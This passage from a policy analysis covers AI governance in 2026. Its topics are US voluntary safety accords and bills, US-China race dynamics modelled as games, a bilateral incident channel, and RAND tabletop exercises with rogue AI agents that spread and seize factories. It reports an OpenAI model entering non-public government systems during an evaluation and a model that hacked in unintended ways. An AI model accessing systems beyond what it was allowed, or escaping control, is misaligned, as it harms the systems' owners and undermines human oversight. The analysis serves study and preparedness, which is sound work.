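| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an auditor from outside; publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
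| End of January 2027 | Bring basic in-house standards for the controls into force; try to have independent directors meet to check that the company is complying |

The dates make the promises easier to check. By New Year's Day, for example, anyone can ask Meta who its auditor is. But a company can meet the December deadlines by hiring people and publishing a plan, and no deadline requires an auditor to finish any work. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. Semafor, the news site that broke the story, still calls the accord nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

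A stricter arrangement may follow. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, which writes rules for its members and fines those who break them, and a federal regulator oversees it. An AI version would come close to level 4 if it had similar powers, but otherwise it would only give the companies another place to meet.

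### The proposals in Congress and Amodei's plan

By early December members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

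| Proposal | What sets it apart | Response level if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | 4, because the government could block a model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | 4 |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow | 4, or 5 if the government used the last power |

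The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and its liability rule addresses a question that the Senate hearing on rogue AI left open. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed the act in January 2027. Formal bills that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

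In November Amodei published his own legislative plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposes that a company that has trained a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

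David Sacks, whose phone call had helped stop the signing in May, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their smaller competitors. Some of Amodei's plan is open to that charge, because a company the size of Anthropic can easily afford risk assessments and resident inspectors, while a start-up might not be able to.

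The waiting period is harder to explain that way, because it would bind whichever company had just built the strongest model, just when that model was most useful for getting further ahead. In late 2026 that company was often Anthropic. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be more likely to ask for rules on everybody else. Sacks could reply that the waiting period is the least certain part of the plan and the most likely to be dropped in negotiation, leaving the parts that suit the incumbents.

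### Why the White House moved

A sceptic could argue that only the vocabulary changed. Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was a hoax, and two weeks later he signed a one-page accord on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Someone can find the idea of an AI takeover ridiculous and still want companies to stop their models breaking into other people's computers. The accord also fits his view that AI needs a strong president more than it needs rules, since its authority comes largely from his personal involvement.

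This reading is mostly right about Trump but doesn't explain why the government kept going. The government created a task force, put the director of national intelligence in charge, and in December set dates for promises it could have let people forget.

The midterm elections may have influenced Trump's decision. He signed the accord five weeks before the vote on 3 November, when both parties were talking about AI and his old strategist Steve Bannon had been demanding compulsory testing for months. At about the same time, campaigners launched Team Human, a movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. The majority for regulation that Segerie described had existed for some time, so it can't by itself explain a sudden move, though a president might pay it more attention as an election approaches. The task force set the deadlines a month after the election, which makes it less likely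 that votes were the main motive.

The companies' preferences explain the form of the accord better than its timing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all welcomed the voluntary order of 2 June (Fortune, 2026). The accord suits them well because it lets each company design its own controls and pick its own auditor. Vance also said on 29 September that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the industry was divided. Amodei and some of the others had asked to go slower, and the accord included only the part of their request that Nvidia and Meta could also accept.

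The remaining explanation, concern among officials, best accounts for what is in the documents. Wiles and Bessent had wanted some form of oversight since the spring, and the Hugging Face breach had added to officials' fears. The accord's line about models that hack "in unintended ways" closely describes that breach, but the companies may have suggested it because they had to account for incidents of their own. The task force's agenda is better evidence of officials' concern, because officials themselves chose to include the control of models.

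Their concern still doesn't mean they expect a catastrophe. An official who thinks runaway agents will be a costly nuisance for years to come could also want early warning of hacks and jailbreaks, and a report on model control. In the spring, Bessent feared for the banks. None of the officials involved has said publicly how likely they consider a disaster on the scale of the IST survey's ten million deaths.

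### Acting without the belief

At the end of 2026, the US executive branch was at level 3 for its voluntary commitments from six companies and level 2 for its task force and risk report. This was no higher than in June, when Trump signed an order for voluntary testing, and lower than during the few weeks when export controls kept Anthropic's models off the market. Officials were now worried about the models themselves as well as hackers, but they were not prepared to require more than before.

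They did this under a president who called the worst fears a hoax. In the decision rule, someone who sets p at zero expects to prevent no harm, and will act only if C is negative, meaning that the action's other benefits outweigh its drawbacks. C was probably negative for Trump, because the accord gave him a ceremony, an answer to critics in both parties, and a set of rivals agreeing with one another under his chairmanship. If his advisers had a higher p, they could get what they wanted without changing his mind about AI, by offering him a measure he had other reasons to like.

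Much of the work didn't need the president's attention. In early August, six weeks before the posts, the White House was reviewing a framework for evaluating new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It refused to publish the result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the refusal "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). The secrecy was a serious weakness because outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests were any good. But officials were examining frontier models before release, and they continued regardless of what the president wrote about hoaxes.

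A leader's disbelief matters more as measures become more burdensome. Officials can run tests, collect reports and negotiate promises on their own authority, and Lutnick showed that they can briefly do more. In May, they asked Trump for an order that he thought might slow American companies down, and one phone call was enough to stop it. Each of the three proposals in Congress would slow companies down much more than that order would have, and each would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

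## The United States and China: whether a shared danger changes a rivalry

Trump called off the signing in May because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and senators raised the same worry at their hearing on rogue AI. They assumed that China would keep going regardless of what the United States did. That might change if both governments came to fear the same catastrophe.

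### A game with two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because each bears the burdens of racing and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). Both therefore race and get 2, though both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Russell sees among AI companies.

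Now suppose both governments believe that if either or both of them race, the risk of catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 2. The last column of the table shows a different case, where the danger falls only on a state that races.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff with no danger | Payoff if any racing endangers both | Payoff if racing endangers only the racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
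| Race | Restrain | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain | Race | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the shared danger, if one state restrains itself, the other gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither side gains by breaking it. But if one state races, the other gets 0 by racing too and −1 by restraining itself, so mutual racing is also stable, and fear of the danger makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one.

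If only one government believes in the danger, both still race. The unconvinced government sees no danger, so it expects to do better by racing whatever the other does. The convinced government anticipates this and races too, because its payoff is then 0 from racing and −1 from holding back. An outside observer could not tell from their behavior which government believed in the danger.

When both are afraid, each still has to guess what the other will do. Let q be the chance that the rival restrains, and d the expected cost of the catastrophe, which is 2 in the example. Restraint pays 3q + (1 − d)(1 − q), and racing pays (4 − d)q + (2 − d)(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other shows that restraint is better when

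q × d > 1

At d = 2, each government has to think the other is more likely than not to show restraint, while at d = 10 any chance above one in ten is enough. This is the earlier decision rule with C set to 1, the advantage that racing always brings. Here d is p × L, and r is q because a state's own restraint prevents the catastrophe only if its rival also shows restraint. A more frightened government needs less trust in its rival, but if q is zero, no amount of fear makes restraint worthwhile.

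Another assumption of the game is that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If one racer lowered each side's payoff by 2 and two racers lowered it by 3.5, a frightened state would hold back even if its rival raced, because its payoff would be −1 instead of −1.5. So a government that thinks its own programme adds a lot to the risk can have a selfish reason to slow down alone.

### What formal models of a race add

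The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking risks. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team with enmity 0 is as happy with that outcome as with its own victory, while a team with enmity 1 minds it as much as a disaster.

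If two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by 0.2, the follower can win only by setting its safety about 0.2 below the leader's. When the leader's safety is s, winning this way is worth s − 0.2 to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is its enmity. The follower prefers to lose as long as s is no more than 0.2 / e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose and still win. At full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can double its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

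In this model, a team with a larger lead can be more cautious, while hostility between teams makes them less willing to be. Extra teams also raise the danger. More surprisingly, the risk also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is barely ahead has to cut its safety to stay ahead. This matters for what rival governments should tell each other. In the two-state game, each needed to know what the other believed and whether it was holding back, but learning exactly how close their best models are could make both less careful.

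Much also depends on who suffers if something goes wrong. In *To regulate or not* (2019), following safety procedures lowers a team's payoff and slows its development, while the risk of ignoring them falls only on the team that does so. The last column of the table applies that assumption to the two-state game. Restraint is better whatever the rival does (3 against 2, and 1 against 0), so a frightened government would stop without waiting for its rival. Germany's decision to close its reactors roughly fits this case. A runaway AI model that could copy itself onto servers anywhere would be closer to the shared danger.

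The two governments could also agree that AI might escape human control but disagree about whether slowing down would help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a takeoff period in which AI speeds up AI research, and separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and it builds up over time. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every gain in capability.

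At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months. A constant state hazard of 1% a month would give about a 16% chance of catastrophe over that period, or 30% if the takeoff were stretched to 36 months. If all the danger came from the steps instead, the slower schedule would include the same steps and the risk would stay at 16%. It would fall to about 9% if researchers used the extra time to make each step half as dangerous. These calculations are simpler than the model, in which the danger rises with capability, but they show why a frightened official might still want to get through the dangerous period quickly.

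Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that racing is in a state's interest at all. They think that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, underestimate the risks, and treat the rival's choice as fixed, although racing makes the rival more likely to race. The last point can matter even without a catastrophe. Suppose American restraint would raise the chance of Chinese restraint from 10% to 70%. In the original game, the United States would then get 2.2 on average from racing and 2.4 from restraint. But the effect has to exceed 50 percentage points, and China has to be able to see that the Americans have slowed down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, which makes a slowdown difficult to see.

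### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Officials from the Biden administration met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's first talks with Xi in 2026 took place in Beijing in mid-May, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. The delegations discussed a protocol for keeping the most powerful models out of the hands of "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The timing and subject suggest that Mythos influenced the discussion.

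Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said then that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators later gave the opposite explanation, that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side took the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, and either explanation could be true even if no one were afraid of AI.

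The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced it alongside tariff cuts and an investment council, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks were a useful venue because they already had staff, a timetable and a senior American, Bessent, who was worried about AI. Bessent fits Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur. He spent the weekend before the Washington summit on the idea of a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

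*‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reported that at the summit Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Late the following night, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council confirming both on 26 September in almost the same words, but with "AI" where the Americans wrote "SI", Trump's new name for the technology. The White House claimed that the two countries had agreed on the new name, while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the change.

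Trump played the agreement down that same Saturday. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about it", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was still rejecting calls to work with China on safety at the start of October, the week he signed the accord with American companies.

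In the two-state game, Trump's reason for refusing is the difference between a payoff of 4 and a payoff of 3. He also called the fear of catastrophe a hoax, so by his own account he was playing the game without danger, in which racing is the correct choice. A Chinese leader who believed he meant this would have to set q close to zero.

### An incident channel without an agreed incident

The channel is the most concrete measure the two governments have agreed on. It resembles the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, except that the convention defined the kind of accident states must report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said publicly what counts as an AI incident, who would staff the channel, or what the country receiving a warning should do.

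The same article mentions that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If the model had entered the systems of a Chinese ministry instead of those of an American ally, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that no American agency was behind it. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A call through the channel would help only if the Americans already knew what their model had done, and OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face breach.

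Governments also have a reason not to tell a rival about an AI accident. Disclosing that a model has escaped reveals how capable the model is, and possibly how to attack the company that built it. Radiation exposed the Soviet attempt to conceal Chernobyl, but a foreign government might not be able to detect an AI accident inside a company's data centre.

Both governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders getting along. This could matter a lot for AI, because one of them had dismissed the subject the same day.

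### What each side said about Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two governments to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list those subjects. Exchanging test methods is probably safer than exchanging results, if *Racing to the Precipice* is right that a race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's capabilities. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

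Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Yet Trump also said that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without describing any, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

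The main claim of an agreement came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second statement is narrower, since "major military actions" might cover little beyond starting a war, while "any military decision" would include a drone choosing a target.

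No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work. Until somebody writes it down, the agreement is a level 1 statement that one government attributes to both. The incident channel and the dialogue are at level 3 at most.

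### The chip rule of 19 November

On the day the presidents met, a new American rule on advanced AI chips took effect. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Under the rule, such data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

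The rule is binding and may slow some of the world's best AI models, but only China's, so it is not the mutual restraint of the two-state game. Whether it counts on the response scale depends on its purpose. Bessent told CNBC that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. An official who believes that would see denying chips to China as a safety measure, but an official who cared only about winning would deny them too.

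*Racing to the Precipice* offers a better argument for the rule than either of these. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful. If the rule increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6. However, the leader has to want to use its lead that way, and Trump had ruled out slowing down. The rule could also make China more hostile. If enmity rose to 0.9, the longer lead would allow a safety level of only 0.33, below the original 0.4.

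China may also respond by making itself harder to slow down. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent said there were few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence, and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States can slow China for a while. But it may have less to offer in a later bargain if Chinese firms no longer want its chips.

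### What China's leaders appear to believe

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists the danger that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration. Chinese officials are therefore at least on the lowest rung of Segerie's ladder, since they know that serious people see a big problem.

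It is much harder to tell whether Xi believes it. He might call for human control because he is afraid of losing it, because slower development suits the country that is behind, or because the message appeals to the many governments that China wants as AI partners. He would say much the same in all three cases, so his speeches are almost no evidence either way. A government that tightly controls what its citizens read and publish may also use "human control" to mean control by the Communist Party, and it could want that without giving much thought to whether AI might escape human control altogether.

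Actions that require sacrifice would be better evidence, as they were for William Casey in 1984. Xi has not publicly offered to stop a training run or admit inspectors to a laboratory. But Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They contrast this with the United States, where in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and where Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

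Chinese scholars' public comments reveal little about what the leadership thinks. After the May summit, a Fudan University (2026) commentary called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising", but academics in China rarely contradict the leader on foreign policy. There is no known Chinese counterpart to the IST survey, and Chinese ministers do not brief reporters against one another as Trump's do. Outsiders rely on official summaries, state media and a few published documents, all of which the authorities expect foreigners to read. These sources show that the idea of losing control of AI has reached the government, but they are not enough to estimate anybody's p.

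### Whether they fear the same thing

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that nobody will be able to control it. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will do much of the work that people do now but will not overturn the balance of power or end civilisation. The first two doctrines largely agree about how powerful AI will become but disagree about whether its operators will stay in charge of it. That disagreement determines whether a leader should want to build superintelligence first or want nobody to build it.

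Trump's public statements mostly fit the dominance doctrine. Bessent's are more mixed, but he fears criminals, hostile states and misunderstandings, and he too wants the United States to stay ahead. The task force's agenda suggests that some American officials do worry about models that their developers cannot control. Xi's words could fit the extinction doctrine, but Chinese policy emphasizes partnerships and domestic industry, which looks closer to the replacement doctrine. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the September summit that each country saw the other as the problem.

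On the available evidence, the two governments appear to share a fear of what others, including each other, might do with AI, and some fear of a war that neither intended. They do not appear to share a fear of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues treat accidental war as a separate danger of the race, alongside falling behind and losing control of AI. A shared fear of war explains the governments' agreements better than a shared fear of AI would. A hotline and a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions both make accidental war less likely without requiring either government to give up a lead.

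This is weaker than the belief that made mutual restraint stable in the two-state game, and it is also private. Even if Xi and several of Trump's advisers each put the danger as high as d = 2, they would keep racing as long as each side thought the other was unconvinced. The dialogue could help if officials used it to tell each other what evidence would persuade them to stop. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither country would lose any of its lead by agreeing there on which incidents to report, so even a president who thinks the danger is a hoax could accept it.

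## Simulated AI crises: what officials chose

No president or minister has yet faced an AI system that nobody could stop, so the events of 2026 can't show how they would respond to one. Researchers have tried to find out with tabletop exercises, in which participants play officials and discuss how to handle an invented crisis. Much of the published evidence comes from RAND, an American research organisation that has advised the US government on security since the 1940s.

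### How the exercises work

RAND's Day After AGI series uses a decades-old method that shares its name with the television film that depressed Reagan. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had already used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation when they ran one on information warfare in 1995. They ran it six times in five months, revising it as they went.

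Each Day After AGI exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. In the usual version, ten to sixteen players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Each player speaks for a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it in real life.

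In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and advise the president. By the second turn the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they advise him again. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first answers. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them.

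Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later compare the notes from several runs of one scenario. They look for the judgments that decided what players recommended, and for the capabilities and plans players wished they had. The analysts report in how many runs a point came up but generally not how many players agreed with it, so a view attributed to "participants" may have been shared by all the players or only by a few who spoke a lot.

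Rich Girven, who works on the series, writes that RAND ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. The exercises took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, with about 13 people in each. He says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

The series does rest on one prediction, though. In the *Infinite Potential* report on Robot Insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write that the effects of AGI are so large and uncertain that the government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect American policy to develop through crises and incidents that demand a response. This is a milder form of the hunch Russell heard from the unnamed executive. The exercises assume it, so they can't confirm it.

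### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, but only 17 were current or former government officials.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior decision-makers | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
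| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The fourth run is therefore the only one in which officials made the decisions among themselves. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The officials came from the defence, state, Treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. Most of those still in government were civil servants, and a few were military officers.

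In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies can't determine who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves, have spread through computer systems around the world, and have begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

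### Who did it

In all four runs, players spent part of the first turn trying to work out who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on it.

| Suspected cause | What players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, with an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
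| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |
| Unknown | Strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications; isolating data centres that might be compromised; planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles |

Players saw the first and third responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for help with its networks. A mistake about the cause could therefore lead the government to confront the country whose help it most needed.

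Whether it is better to mobilise against China or cooperate with it depends on the chance, c, that China launched the attack rather than a rogue AI. Suppose that mobilising when the AI is to blame does 100 units of harm, because the AI spreads while two nuclear powers prepare to fight, and that cooperating when China is to blame does 40. The right response does negligible harm by comparison. The expected harm is then 100 × (1 − c) from mobilising and 40 × c from cooperating, so mobilising is better only if c is above 100/140, or about 71%.

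At c = 60%, an adviser who thinks China probably did it should still recommend cooperation, because the expected loss is 24 rather than 40. An investigation that settled the question would eliminate that loss, so he should wait for it if the expected loss from the delay is less than 24. But a colleague who expects an imminent invasion of Taiwan might swap the losses he assigns to the two possible mistakes, which would make her threshold 29%. They could then give the president opposite advice even if they agreed about the evidence.

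The costs are invented, but the calculation explains why players in every run wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. It also explains the appeal of the measures in the table's last row, which RAND's analysts call no-regret responses. Officials can start on these measures within hours because the measures' value doesn't depend on c.

Older simulations without rogue AI had a similar result. The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces a report on three cyber war games in which responses became slower and more tentative as players grew less sure that a government was behind the attack. One player described having to "hurry up and wait". In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players who didn't know whether more attacks were coming leaned towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Officials who don't know who attacked them or whether it will happen again would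 feel pressure both to wait and to act.

Real attacks can be even harder to assign to one row of the table. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacking campaign against South Korean financial organisations. A hacker from China allegedly used tools built on Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Claude Code, an American product, where to sell it. A South Korean minister could blame the hacker, China's failure to control its hackers, or the developers of the Chinese or American models.

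The players of Robot Insurgency got their answer after a week and had no reason to doubt it. The Hugging Face breach suggests that a week is realistic when the developer has the logs and admits fault, as OpenAI did. If the agents were running on stolen computers, or belonged to a government that denied responsibility, officials might wait months for an answer or never get one.

American security officials would also already have a suspect. They have had years of briefings about Chinese hackers inside power and water networks, so many would begin with a high c if those networks failed. An AI attack could look very much like the Chinese attack they were expecting.

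### What players wanted against a rogue AI

Once they knew that AI agents were to blame, players in every run wanted to hit back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible if the agents had spread as far as the scenario described. These players had no doubt about the danger, but r in the decision rule had fallen sharply before they met. The government would therefore have to build most of what they asked for before a crisis.

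The players wanted to be able to shut down particular robots, vehicles and control systems without shutting down all of them. But they weren't sure what was connected to what, which infrastructure was most vulnerable, or whether the government could carry out a large shutdown. Private companies own most of these systems, and many of the robots may come from abroad, so the government would need those companies' cooperation at very short notice. Some players suggested building physical off switches into machines, because an AI that controlled the software could ignore a software switch. Others raised the security and civil rights problems of putting off switches in so many products.

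Players in all the runs also wanted backups for critical systems, in case those in use were beyond recovery. In one run they realised that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too, so they might not be able to trust the messages they sent to coordinate the rest of the response. Players also wanted people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, work out its motives and perhaps find a way to talk to it. Many noted that most people with those skills work for AI companies.

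In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public. Some thought that in a crisis on this scale the government might need something like civil defence, with citizens destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes might destroy systems needed to end the crisis. The players did not reach agreement in either run.

All four groups considered cooperation with China vital in the second turn, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such emergency. About sixteen months later the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents. There is no evidence that the exercises influenced this decision. The players had also imagined a more ambitious channel, one that would familiarize both sides with the threat before an emergency.

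Smith and colleagues record seven capabilities and five plans that players wanted, and none of them is a halt to the development of more powerful AI. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would take better AI, and one of the five plans is for keeping research on it going during a cyberattack. Even with rogue agents running factories, players mostly recommended defensive measures.

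The format partly explains this. RAND asks players how they would respond to a crisis, and a ban on training new models does little about agents that have already escaped. Players might have shown more restraint if asked a different question, such as what laws to propose a month later. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that officials who are fully convinced an AI is out of control will automatically want to slow AI down. A rogue AI could plausibly make Americans want more AI under their own control, much as Sputnik made them want more rockets.

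### When players have to judge the danger themselves

Players in Robot Insurgency were told what the danger was, but players in another scenario, Two Moonshots, had to decide for themselves, and they disagreed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

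Players first had to decide whether to believe the claims they were given. China's timetable might be unrealistic, and the company had an obvious interest in exaggerating. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly, and IST's respondents wanted much the same a year later. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended investment and looser energy regulation. Some players considered giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

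The players then split according to what they thought AGI would do. Those who believed the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage advised more aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed the safety risks were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

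This is some of the clearest evidence that beliefs about catastrophic AI risk affect what policymakers recommend. Everyone had the same briefing and options, but only the players who feared the technology itself would accept restraint. This split closely matches the one between the dominance and extinction doctrines, and it fits the two-state game with a shared danger.

However, players could have adopted views of AGI that supported policies they already favored. A player who had spent a career competing with China, for example, might prefer to race and so play down the safety risks. RAND didn't assign beliefs to players at random, so this explanation remains possible.

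In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players in all four runs wanted to work with China, while in Two Moonshots only some did. The groups and crises differed, but the most likely reason for the near-consensus in Robot Insurgency is that its script had removed the disagreement about the danger. The IST survey is consistent with this explanation. Its respondents, who had not been told that rogue agents were already loose in every country, had little faith in international coordination.

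### A virus made with AI

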